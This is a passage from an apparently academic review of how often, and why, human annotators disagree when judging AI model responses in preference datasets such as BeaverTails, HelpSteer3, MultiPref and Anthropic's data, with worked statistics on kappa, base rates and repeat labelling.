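Two other datasets would allow a similar comparison. One is MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two domain experts separately judged each pair for helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the data also include how long each annotation took. A researcher could check whether experts agree about truthfulness more often than crowdworkers do, and whether hurried judgements explain the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues calculated agreement only for overall preference, and found a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268 with all annotations included.

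*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the other dataset, to which more than 13,500 volunteers contributed. The volunteers rated messages for quality, creativity, humour, helpfulness, violence and rudeness. They also ranked competing replies, but the project merged each set of rankings into a single order, which hides how far they disagreed. A kappa for humour would need to be interpreted as carefully as the one for coherence, because the average humour score is only 0.72 out of 4.

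### Helpfulness without correctness

BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University, comes close to separating disagreement about helpfulness from disagreement about facts. Its prompts are questions that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had annotators label each response as safe or unsafe, then rank the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the larger release, annotators agreed with one another at these rates:

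| Judgement | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Whether a response is safe | 81.68% |
| Which response is more helpful | 62.39% |
| Which response is more harmless | 60.91% |

Annotators ranked responses for helpfulness under instructions to ignore safety and correctness and consider only whether a response addressed the question and gave the person what they wanted. A detailed, workable plan for a crime therefore counted as more helpful than a vague one. If annotators followed these instructions, the 38% disagreement about helpfulness cannot come from disputes about facts. A preference for longer answers can't explain much of it either, since the responses averaged only 61 words.

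The responses probably explain much of the disagreement. They all came from Alpaca-7B, a small model, with settings that made its output vary a good deal, and many pairs may have had no clearly better response. The instructions also discouraged ties by asking annotators to treat responses as equal only when they were completely equal. BeaverTails therefore shows that annotators can disagree often without a factual dispute, but its 62% figure is no guide to how often people disagree about the helpfulness of better assistants.

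Agreement on the safety label remains much higher than agreement on the two rankings after correcting for chance. With about 45% of responses labelled safe, the label has a kappa of about 0.63, while the rankings have kappas of about 0.25 and 0.22. The low figure for harmlessness is surprising because the rules required annotators to rank every safe response above every unsafe one. Annotators who started from the same labels would therefore have had to agree on any pair with one safe and one unsafe response, so agreement on the remaining pairs was probably below 61%.

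### Gun control, marijuana and the researchers' standards

Ji and colleagues also report that for the first two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked the responses in a single step, and often disagreed with the researchers about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like. They disagreed most sharply about how an assistant should handle sensitive topics, such as gun control and marijuana legalization, and about how correct a response must be to count as harmless. The researchers rejected every batch from those two weeks.

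They then split the task in two, so that annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, and then ranked the responses. The contractor's managers met the researchers in person and passed on annotators' questions almost every day for two months. Over that time, agreement in the quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers credit the new procedure with an increase of about 15%.

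These rates measure how often the annotators' work matched the researchers' standards, not how often annotators agreed with one another. The researchers checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if agreement was at least 90%, so the annotators eventually reached the level the researchers had required. The two kinds of agreement are consistent. Two people who each match the researchers on 90% of yes-or-no labels, and make their mistakes independently, would agree with each other 82% of the time, and the rate in the finished dataset is 81.68%.

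The annotators had learned rules that specified how to label disputed cases. On controversial topics, a safe response had to be neutral and present both sides, and a strong opinion was unsafe. Factual errors made a response unsafe only if they affected personal safety, law or morality. In one example from the instructions, the question is what happened on January 6th, and the response describes a Ukrainian presidential election supposedly held that day in 2021. The instructions classify this response as safe because the mistake endangers nobody. A response stating that it is safe to eat 4,000 mg of salt is unsafe.

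The annotators' own opinions about gun control may not have changed. Another team could have trained its annotators to apply the opposite rule, that a good assistant takes a position, just as consistently. Ji and colleagues recognise that demanding 100% agreement could introduce more of the research team's biases. They add that their annotators came from similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data.

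Breaking a judgement into yes-or-no questions seems to have worked well for the safety label. The rankings had no such questions, and even in the finished dataset, annotators agreed on them just over 60% of the time.

### General, STEM, code and multilingual prompts

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is the largest source for comparing agreement across prompt types. It contains over 40,000 preference pairs in four subsets. Annotators chose the better response on a six-point scale, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The standard deviations below are for the combined preferences, and the last column uses the same formula as the HelpSteer2 table.

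| Prompts | Pairs | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Standard deviation | Typical difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 0.894 | 2.06 | 0.95 |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 1.92 | 0.87 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 1.70 | 0.91 |
| All | 40,476 | 0.890 | 1.95 | 0.91 |

The kappas for science, code and general requests are almost identical, though one might expect more agreement about science and code, where an answer can be plainly wrong. But Wang and colleagues calculated these kappas after three rounds of removal. First, they dropped a pair if any annotator thought neither response was valid. Then they kept the three closest of the three to five annotations on each remaining pair. Finally, they dropped pairs on which those three still differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that somebody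 had missed something important.

Under the last rule, a pair can stay if two annotators slightly prefer opposite responses, because their choices of −1 and 1 are two points apart. If either preference is stronger, the choices are at least three points apart and the pair must be removed. The annotations that NVIDIA kept therefore happen to contain no diverging preferences, as Zhang and colleagues define them. Such preferences made up 24% of the unfiltered HelpSteer2 pairs.

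The near-equal kappas therefore cannot show that people disagree equally often about science, code and everything else. The filter may have removed 5% of the pairs in one subset and 25% in another, and left both with a kappa of 0.9. The share of pairs removed from each subset would better measure how contested it was.

HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier set of direct comparisons with the same kind of filtering, has a kappa of 0.878. Zhang and colleagues found less than half that, 0.389, for HelpSteer2 with every annotation included, although the two figures are based on different scales.

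Kappa was lower for multilingual prompts because annotators gave more slight preferences, so the scores varied less. Their scores were as close together in points as those for other prompts, so the lower kappa is not good evidence of more disagreement either. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the other three subsets, may have trained them to give stronger judgements. The multilingual annotators came from Translated. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between good and bad models.

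Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge STEM prompts and software engineering experience to judge code, but general prompts had no such requirement. If experts agree more than other people, their expertise could have offset the effect of any extra difficulty in the material. Under the guidelines, annotators judged code not only on correctness but also on whether it had enough comments and followed established style.

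An earlier NVIDIA experiment measured agreement without this filtering, though on a small sample. Wang and colleagues asked 12 volunteers with a background in computing to rank three models' responses to the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench, a test that covers writing, roleplay, reasoning, mathematics, coding and three other categories. Three volunteers ranked the responses to each question, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.383. The categories averaged only ten questions each, too few to show whether the volunteers disagreed more about roleplay than about mathematics.

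### Prompts that a model expected to be divisive

Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to pick out the prompts most likely to divide people and then read those prompts, rather than measuring agreement on categories chosen in advance. The prompts came from WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to AI assistants.

The reward model had learned from HelpSteer2's individual scores to predict how annotators' ratings of a response would spread across the 1-to-5 scale. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues took responses from five leading assistants, multiplied each response's predicted probability of a 1 by its predicted probability of a 5, and averaged the five products. A prompt ranked high if its responses seemed likely to get both 1s and 5s.

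They read the 50 highest-ranked prompts, the top 5%. For 21 of them (42%), some assistants complied while others refused. Another eight (16%) were underspecified. The three highest-ranked prompts included a request to describe a person in a linked photo and estimate their height, and a request for a violent and suggestive story about two video-game characters. At least one assistant declined each of these requests.

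The third prompt shows that a refusal can involve a question of fact. The user linked to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution by several methods. One assistant thanked the user for the image and gave an answer. Another replied that it could not view images and asked the user to type out the problem. If the first assistant could not see the picture either, it had invented the integral it solved, and an annotator who didn't open the link might not know.

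The 42% is a share of predicted disputes, because no humans rated these responses for the analysis. The predictions are not very reliable. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on HelpSteer2 pairs, it scored 0.648 at separating sharply disputed pairs from the rest, where 0.5 is chance.

The method also tends to pick out refusals. A refusal may get the lowest score from an annotator who thinks the request is harmless and the highest from one who thinks it is dangerous. Few people would give a good answer the lowest score just because it was too long. Multiplying the chances of a 1 and a 5 therefore picks out disputes about whether to answer at all and misses milder disputes about style, even if those are far more common. Of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs that Zhang and colleagues coded by hand, only 4% had one response that complied and one that refused.

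Without knowing how many of the lower-ranked prompts also produced a mixture of compliance and refusal, we cannot tell from the 42% how much more divisive such prompts are than others. The analysis does suggest where the most extreme disagreements may be, which is how Zhang and colleagues used it. They recommend removing such prompts from benchmarks in which an AI judge picks a winner, because in all 21 cases WildBench's judge preferred the response that complied.

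The three lowest-ranked prompts are a question about walkable cities, a question about careers in mining engineering, and a long plea for advice from a 20-year-old who hates university and is afraid to tell a strict father. The assistants gave similar answers to the plea, although personal advice might seem an obvious source of disagreement, and an AI judge scored the two answers it compared 8 and 9 out of 10. A low ranking means only that the model did not predict extreme scores in both directions. It is not evidence that the advice was good or that annotators would have noticed bad advice.

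### Prompts about values

*Hidden Consensus* looks at prompts on which cultural, religious or regional background might affect what people accept. The researchers drew the topics from Malaysian websites and podcasts, and had language models write the prompts and three responses to each. Twenty Malaysian participants judged the responses, with three people per prompt for 107 prompts. They decided whether each response was acceptable instead of choosing a winner, so they could accept all three or none.

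For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority. According to the paper, this suggests that several answers can each have real support, and that picking a single winner hides the others.

The participants' high acceptance rate weakens that interpretation. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random with that probability, a given response would have won a majority about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses, which is almost exactly what the study found. The result shows that these participants were fairly easy to satisfy, but not that they agreed about which responses were acceptable.

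The study also included no everyday requests, such as recipes or coding tasks, for comparison, so it cannot show that people disagree more about values than about other subjects. Its method is still useful because choosing between two responses can create a disagreement that judging each one separately would not. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined Malaya. Two annotators who had to choose between the dates might give opposite answers, even if each would have accepted both.

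## What researchers find when they read the disputed pairs

Agreement figures for response dimensions and prompt types show where annotators differ, but not why. Zhang and colleagues looked for the reasons by reading pairs on which annotators had clearly disagreed and recording what each dispute seemed to be about. They concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. Their counts show that style comes up in more disputes than errors do, but this is weak evidence about what makes people disagree, because they did not code any pairs on which annotators agreed.

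### How they chose and coded the pairs

Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, previously available only in merged form. For MultiPref, 189 people from the recruitment website Prolific judged about 225 pairs each. For HelpSteer2, roughly 1,000 people working for Scale AI, all in the United States, judged about 75 each.

The study covers only pairs with diverging preferences, where annotators preferred different responses and at least one of those preferences was more than slight. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response instead of stating how strongly they preferred one, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. Suppose one annotator gives the two responses 4 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 4. Both preferences are slight, so the study excludes the pair. It would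 include the pair if a third annotator gave the responses 2 and 4.

MultiPref has more diverging pairs than HelpSteer2 (39% vs. 24%) and a lower weighted kappa (0.268 vs. 0.389), but its annotators may not have had more varied tastes. Four people judged every MultiPref pair, compared with an average of about 3.4 per response in HelpSteer2, and each extra annotator makes disagreement more likely. MultiPref also includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which people wrote to provoke harmful replies.

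Zhang and colleagues read a random sample of 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of causes of disagreement. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could give a pair several causes. Kappa between the coders was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. This measure is strict because it counted two coders as agreeing only if they listed exactly the same causes. A version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping lists was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively.

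The coders therefore often interpreted a dispute the same way. But they applied a list their own team had written, and they inferred the causes from the text of each pair. They report no interviews with annotators about their choices.

### The ten causes

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Gold or silver necklace: 356 words or 53 |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Two cities' hot pots: a list of features or a section for each city |
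| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky": two nonsense poems |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat: with or without the Copenhagen interpretation |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a self-description or a mock command line |
| Refusal against refusal | 20% | 0% | Why Latinos are privileged: two ways of challenging the question |
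| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% | A video game about overthrowing the US government: ideas or an apology |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% | Physically disciplining a pet: a refusal or a list |
| Refusal over capabilities | 4% | 4% | A sum in garbled spelling: giving up or guessing what it means |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | A question in number theory: two unsuitable algorithms |

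The shares add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2, so the average pair has about 1.6 causes. Some of the overlap comes from the refusal categories. Two of them, "safety" and "capabilities", are reasons for refusing, while the other two describe how the responses compare, so one pair can easily fall under both kinds. In HelpSteer2, the 4% of pairs under "capabilities" and the 4% where one response complies and the other refuses may well be the same pairs.

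The four style rows overlap, so adding them does not give the share of disputes that involve style. That share could be anywhere from 44% to 100% in HelpSteer2, where the rows sum to 108%, and from 38% to 82% in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues write that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements, but they do not explain how they calculated that figure. Counting every dispute without an error in a response would give a figure above 75%, since those make up 86% of the MultiPref disputes and 76% of the HelpSteer2 disputes. That count would include disputes over refusals, which are not always about taste.

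Some of the disputes in the style and refusal rows are partly about substance. Zhang and colleagues define verbosity as the level of detail, explanation or examples, so a dispute about length can also be about whether an answer left out something useful. The longer necklace answer covers considerations that the shorter one omits. In the pair about Latinos, one response states that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other states that they are not privileged. These are different claims about the world as well as different ways of handling a loaded question.

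None of the ten causes covers bad advice. If one response told the 20-year-old who hates university to drop out and another suggested talking to a tutor first, neither would contain a factual error. A coder who thought one suggestion much wiser would have no obvious category for that judgment, and might choose a difference in length or an unclear request instead. The table therefore cannot show how often annotators disagree about the quality of advice.

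### How many pairs the percentages rest on

Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the percentages come from the 100 pairs they used to draw up the list or the 50 they coded afterwards. They probably come from the 50, because any share of 50 pairs is an even percentage, and 17 of the 18 shares above zero are even. With 100 pairs, odd and even percentages would be about equally common, and the chance of getting at least 17 even ones would be about 1 in 14,000. The one odd percentage, 5% for complying against refusing in MultiPref, may be a misprint.

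Either way the samples are small. These are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula:

| Cause and dataset | Share | If 50 pairs | If 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity, MultiPref | 38% | 26–52% | 29–48% |
| Verbosity, HelpSteer2 | 44% | 31–58% | 35–54% |
| Errors, MultiPref | 14% | 7–26% | 9–22% |
| Errors, HelpSteer2 | 24% | 14–37% | 17–33% |
| Refusal against refusal, MultiPref | 20% | 11–33% | 13–29% |
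| Refusal against refusal, HelpSteer2 | 0% | 0–7% | 0–4% |

The samples are too small to show whether errors are more common in HelpSteer2's disputes than in MultiPref's. The difference in refusals is too large to be due to chance, but MultiPref's provocative prompts are enough to explain it.

With 50 pairs, verbosity's 24-point lead over errors in MultiPref is fairly secure, because the margin of error is at most 19 points either way. In HelpSteer2 the lead is 20 points, but the margin could be as large as 22, depending on how many pairs involve both verbosity and errors. These margins cover only sampling error and would be wider if they also accounted for coders reading the same pair differently.

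### Mistakes in responses and mistakes by annotators

Zhang and colleagues call the last category "annotation errors" in the abstract of the full paper and "genuine errors" in an earlier workshop abstract, while their table lists hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors under it. In their example, the error is in the responses. The user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One response offers Pollard's rho algorithm, which finds factors of a number, and the other offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes. Neither algorithm finds a generator, although factoring is a step in testing a candidate.

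A mistake in a response can divide annotators because only some notice it, or because all notice it but disagree about how much it matters. Zhang and colleagues mention both possibilities. Annotators also make mistakes of their own, such as misclicking or skipping a paragraph, and these can affect any pair.

The list has no category for annotators' own mistakes. If a tired annotator picks the wrong necklace answer by accident, a coder who reads the pair will see a long response, a short response and a split vote, and will probably record a dispute about verbosity. The low shares for errors therefore do not show that annotators rarely make mistakes.

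The high share of diverging pairs doesn't rule out carelessness either. In the earlier example, where every pair has a better response and each annotator misses it 16% of the time, about half of the pairs would have at least one dissenting vote out of four. Some of those wouldn't count as diverging, because every preference would be slight, but carelessness alone could still produce a rate near MultiPref's 39%.

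Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this account, in which annotators choose at random between equally good responses. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge compare the responses in pairs with different levels of annotator agreement. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs, close to the 73.1% for pairs on which no annotator opposed the majority and well above the 42.6% for pairs that most annotators called a tie. On HelpSteer2 the three figures are 57.3%, 64.6% and 51.9%, so the diverging pairs fall in between. But the judge would also pick a winner if one response were better and some annotators had missed it.

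Zhang and colleagues' models that predict a spread of opinion can tell disputed pairs from agreed ones better than chance, so annotators' votes must depend at least partly on the text. But the disagreement could still come from mistakes. Annotators probably make more of them on long or technical responses, so a model could pick out disputed pairs by learning which texts are hard to judge.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) offers more direct evidence on inattention by recording how annotators move between the prompt and the two responses, on both agreed and disputed items. Annotators who read less of a response did not disagree more, which suggests that haste is not the main problem. Longer reading paths and looping back and forth were associated with disagreement, while returning to a section was associated with agreement. Annotators who go back and forth may be torn between two good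 answers or struggling to work out which is correct, so the reading paths don't show the cause of disagreement either.

If MultiPref's disputes arose only because its experts caught errors that its crowdworkers missed, the two experts on each disputed pair would prefer one response and the two crowdworkers would prefer the other. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreement between pools of annotators on individual items, but differences in either knowledge or taste could explain it. MultiPref also judged expertise by education, and a degree does not guarantee knowledge of the subject in a particular prompt.

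### What one vote from each annotator can and cannot settle

More votes of the same kind would not separate taste from random mistakes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this for a forced choice between two responses in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* If annotators split evenly on a pair, they might all be choosing at random, half might firmly prefer one response and half the other, or none might have a preference but the interface made them choose. All three cases produce the same votes, so recruiting a thousand annotators would only show more precisely that the split is even.

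A tie option can reveal how many people have no preference, and MultiPref has one. To find out how much of the disagreement is stable, researchers have to ask the same annotator about the same pair again. Saravanan and colleagues derive a simple relation:

(rate at which two annotators disagree) − (rate at which one annotator reverses on a repeat) = τ/2.

Here τ is the variance between annotators in their typical answer, with the two responses scored as −1 and 1. It is 0 if annotators have no lasting differences and 1 if they are firmly and evenly split. If two annotators disagree half the time and a single annotator reverses their own answer 10% of the time, τ is 0.8, so most of the disagreement is stable. If a single annotator also reverses half the time, τ is 0.

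The relation assumes that an annotator's second answer doesn't depend on the first, except through that person's lasting views. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it would look more consistent than they are. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data.

Stable disagreement can also come from differences in knowledge, not just taste. An annotator who knows no number theory will probably fail to notice the wrong algorithm on a second reading too. Repeat judgements can therefore rule out fatigue and misplaced clicks, but not a lasting gap in knowledge. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither MultiPref nor HelpSteer2 includes repeats. A researcher who could link votes to annotators could still check whether people who choose the shorter response in one dispute also choose it in others. With about 225 judgements per person in MultiPref, a consistent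 taste for short answers should be visible.

Sorting disagreements into preferences and mistakes may also be too simple. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the position paper discussed earlier, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of findings in behavioural science that people answer questions they have no real opinion on and construct preferences on the spot from whatever cues are at hand. An annotator with no view about necklaces might choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough. Coding that choice as a taste for detail would overstate how settled the annotator's preference was.

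### The missing comparison with agreed pairs

The coders read only disputed pairs, so even if they identified every cause correctly, their table can't show whether differences in length lead to disputes. It gives the share of disputes that involve a difference in length. Answering the question would require the share of pairs with such a difference that annotators dispute.

How often a feature appears in disputed pairs can be very different from how often annotators dispute pairs with that feature. Suppose annotators dispute 300 of the 1,000 pairs in an invented dataset. Of those disputes, 114 (38%) involve verbosity and 42 (14%) involve an error, the same shares as in MultiPref. Across all 1,000 pairs, the responses differ in verbosity in 380, and at least one response contains an error in 60. Annotators therefore dispute 30% of the pairs that differ in verbosity and 70% of the pairs with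 an error.

| Pairs | Number | Disputed | Dispute rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Responses differ in verbosity | 380 | 114 | 30% |
| Responses do not differ in verbosity | 620 | 186 | 30% |
| At least one response contains an error | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Neither response contains an error | 940 | 258 | 27% |

Differences in verbosity appear in nearly three times as many disputed pairs as errors do, but only because they are common across the whole dataset. They don't affect whether annotators dispute a pair, whereas an error raises the dispute rate from 27% to 70%.

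Other numbers would reverse the result. If only 150 of the 1,000 pairs differed in verbosity and 420 contained an error, the dispute rates would be 76% and 10%. The disputed pairs, and therefore the coders' table, would be exactly the same. In general,

dispute rate for a feature = (share of disputes with the feature × overall dispute rate) / share of all pairs with the feature.

The first term comes from the table, the second comes from the selection rule, and the third would have to come from agreed pairs. A feature goes with a higher dispute rate only if it is more common among disputed pairs than among agreed ones. In MultiPref, this would be true of verbosity if fewer than 38% of agreed pairs differed noticeably in verbosity, and of errors if fewer than 14% of agreed pairs contained one.

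Coding agreed pairs would take much less work than collecting new judgements. The coders should not know which pairs annotators disputed, because someone who knows that people disagreed will look for a reason and usually find one. With about 200 pairs of each kind, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of, say, 38% among disputed pairs and 25% among agreed ones.

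### What Zhang and colleagues could reply

They could answer that a share of disputes is the right measure for their purpose, which was to describe disputes rather than predict them. A developer may want to know how much disagreement would remain if assistants stopped making errors. In the invented dataset, removing every error could settle at most 42 of the 300 disputes, no matter how strongly errors divide people.

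This reply holds for errors. Even at the top of the widest interval, errors appear in only 37% of HelpSteer2's disputes, so most disputes probably don't involve an error that the coders noticed. But the coders may have missed some errors, in which case they would have attributed those disputes to something else.

The reply works less well for verbosity, because a difference in verbosity can appear in a disputed pair without adding a dispute. In the example, 27% of pairs without errors are disputed. At that rate, about 16 of the 60 pairs with errors would be disputed even if errors had no effect. Errors therefore add about 26 disputes, while differences in verbosity add none, even though they appear in far more disputed pairs than errors do.

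Zhang and colleagues could also object that their coders judged which differences explained each dispute, rather than noting every difference between the two responses. If those judgements were right, then 114 disputes were about verbosity, and how often verbosity differs in agreed pairs would not matter. The coders' agreement with one another gives their judgements some support, but they could all be assuming that a visible difference in length must be the reason for a split vote. Asking them to predict which pairs were disputed in a mixture of agreed and disputed pairs would test that assumption.

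### Methods that extract reasons automatically

Several newer methods use language models to find the reasons behind annotators' choices in whole datasets, not only in the disputed pairs. Most of this work explains which response people chose, but it could still provide the missing counts for agreed pairs.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks down the numerical representation of a text into a small number of active features. People can often describe these features in words, such as a friendly tone or the use of lists. Across seven datasets, the paper separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from the preferences that annotators express. For example, a dataset in which both responses are always about the same length cannot show whether people like long answers. The base-rate argument needs a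 similar separation for disputes, between how often the responses differ on a feature and whether people disagree more when the responses differ on it.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to read labelled pairs and propose written principles that would explain the labels, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then checks whether each remaining principle favours the first response in each pair, favours the second or isn't relevant. The method keeps the principles that predict more choices correctly than incorrectly and are relevant to at least 10% of the pairs.

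This test guards against reasons that only sound plausible. Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on small artificial datasets built from known rules, including a preference for cats over dogs, and the principles it produced often came close to the rules. They also reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a dataset with four annotators per pair. An AI judge matched 27% of the reversed labels using its own standards and 66% using principles extracted from other reversed pairs. The coders' explanations of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 disputes have not been tested on new pairs in a similar way.

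The AlpacaEval experiment doesn't explain disagreement, because Findeis and colleagues reduced the four votes to a majority and broke ties at random. But their method could work if pairs were labeled as disputed or agreed instead. The model could compare the two groups and propose features that divide people, and testing every pair would show how often each feature occurs in each group. The 10% cutoff would have to be removed. In the invented dataset, it would discard errors, which are the best predictor of a dispute but occur in only 6% of pairs.

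Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ask a language model for reasons to choose either option in each comparison, condense the reasons into a short list of named dimensions, and score the options on each. For assistant responses, 15 named dimensions capture about 6% of the variation in the numerical representations of the texts. The best possible set of 15 would capture roughly 40% if people didn't need to be able to name the dimensions. For moral dilemmas, films and wines, similar lists of named dimensions capture 14–17%.

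The 6% measures how responses differ from one another, not how well the dimensions predict people's choices, and many of the unnamed differences may not matter to anyone. But it is a reason to doubt that a short list of named causes covers everything annotators might react to. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran their experiments with human participants on moral dilemmas and films, so it is not yet known whether the unnamed differences affect choices between assistant responses.

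## Studies that label the same responses again

Several researchers have had people judge the same responses twice, or in two formats, to test whether a pair that divides annotators would also divide others, or the same ones on another day. Anyone who reads disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed assumes that it would. Annotators often contradicted their own judgments, which limits how much of the disagreement between people can be attributed to differences in taste.

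### The same pairs, rated and compared

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) uses 720 preference pairs from Anthropic's data, half from the helpful subset and half from the harmless one. In one example, a user insists on being told how to steal a car. One response suggests using Uber instead, and the other explains why people should follow the law.

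After an hour of training, 33 graduate students judged about 40 pairs of responses each, with two annotators per pair. Each student judged the same pairs in two formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format, they scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses together and could call either one a little better or much better, or express no preference. They were told to judge "quality", which was deliberately left undefined.

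Two separate scores also imply a preference, or a tie if they are equal, so the formats can be compared:

| Judgements compared | Same result | One tie, one choice | Opposite choices | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, separate ratings | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two annotators, direct comparison | 59% | 22% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One annotator, ratings against comparison | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.50 |

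The strict agreement rates in the first column are low partly because students could rate two responses as tied, which they did in 20% of direct comparisons. Without those ties, agreement is about 72%, close to the usual 73% and well above the 63% that Bai and colleagues reported for Anthropic's data.

Dsouza and Kovatchev did not find direct comparisons clearly more reliable than ratings, though developers often prefer comparisons because they expect them to be. Direct comparisons produced fewer ties but more opposite choices. If a tie against a choice counts as half an agreement, agreement is 70% for both formats.

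The 60% in the last row is more surprising, because a student's own ratings and comparisons matched about as often as two students' comparisons did. But the students never repeated a judgement in the same format, so the 40% mismatch includes ordinary changes of mind as well as any effect of the format.

Dsouza and Kovatchev do not report separate results for the helpful and harmless halves, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether people disagree more about useful answers or about how to handle dangerous requests. Other researchers could calculate this from the data they have published.

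### Whether the same pairs stay disputed

Dsouza and Kovatchev call an item ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. In direct comparisons, this matches Zhang and colleagues' definition of diverging preferences. They found that 13% of the comparisons and 9.8% of the ratings were ambiguous. The 13% is lower than the 24% in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, but those datasets had more annotators per pair.

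The ambiguous items in one format were mostly different from those in the other. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, on a measure that is 1 when the sets are identical, and the correlation between the amount of disagreement in one format and in the other was only 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that difficulty depends more on how people judge an item than on the item itself.

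An overlap of 0.25 is low, but it is higher than the 0.11 or so expected from two unrelated sets of these sizes. Some of the mismatch comes from the definitions. Suppose a strict student rates two responses 1 and 2, and a generous student rates them 4 and 5. Their ratings differ by three points on each response, so they look ambiguous, even though both students prefer the second response, would agree in a direct comparison, and have not changed their minds.

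Another difficulty is that two annotators are a poor test of how divisive a pair is. If a pair divides the population evenly, two people drawn at random will still agree half the time. Ten annotators would do much better:

| Result | Population splits 50 to 50 | Population splits 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators disagree | 50% | 18% |
| At least three of ten choose the less popular response | 89% | 7% |

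If a fifth of the pairs in a dataset split people evenly and the rest split them 90 to 10, nearly 60% of the disagreements between two annotators would be over pairs with a clear favourite. The two annotators would also agree on half of the evenly split pairs, which would then look uncontroversial. Data with two annotators per pair therefore can't establish that universally ambiguous pairs are rare.

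The same two students judged each pair in both formats, so this sampling error did not reduce the overlap, as it would have with new annotators in the second format. Two students with firm opposite preferences should have disagreed in both formats, and two with the same firm preference should have agreed in both. Apart from the effect of strict and generous marking, the overlap could be this low only if some students changed their answers.

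If the students changed their ratings at random, the overlap could be low even with a fixed group of contested pairs. Suppose students chose at random from the five points of each scale on some pairs, and never differed by three or more points on the rest. Each format would then show a large disagreement on 24% of the contested pairs, and the overlap would be 0.24, almost exactly what Dsouza and Kovatchev found. This isn't a realistic model of the data, because the contested group would have to include roughly half of all pairs, but it shows that an overlap of 0.25 doesn't rule out some pairs being much more contested than others.

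For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses. Where the two formats gave different results, annotators had given the two responses closer ratings, and they also disagreed with one another more often in the direct comparisons. A small difference in quality seems to make a pair more sensitive to the format and more likely to divide annotators.

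### How much the format matters

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons disagree for about 60% of pairs, mostly because one format gives a tie and the other a winner. In their 500 human comparisons, this happened 45% of the time. The two formats gave opposite winners 14.2% of the time and the same result 40.6% of the time. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one in about 66% of cases.

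They also measured agreement within the comparison format by checking one annotator's choices against the majority of three others, and found 62.7% agreement. If one side chose a tie and the other picked a response, that counted as half an agreement. Scoring the match between ratings and comparisons the same way gives 63%, so changing the format caused little disagreement beyond what already existed between people. Different people may have done the rating and the comparing, in which case the 63% also includes differences between people.

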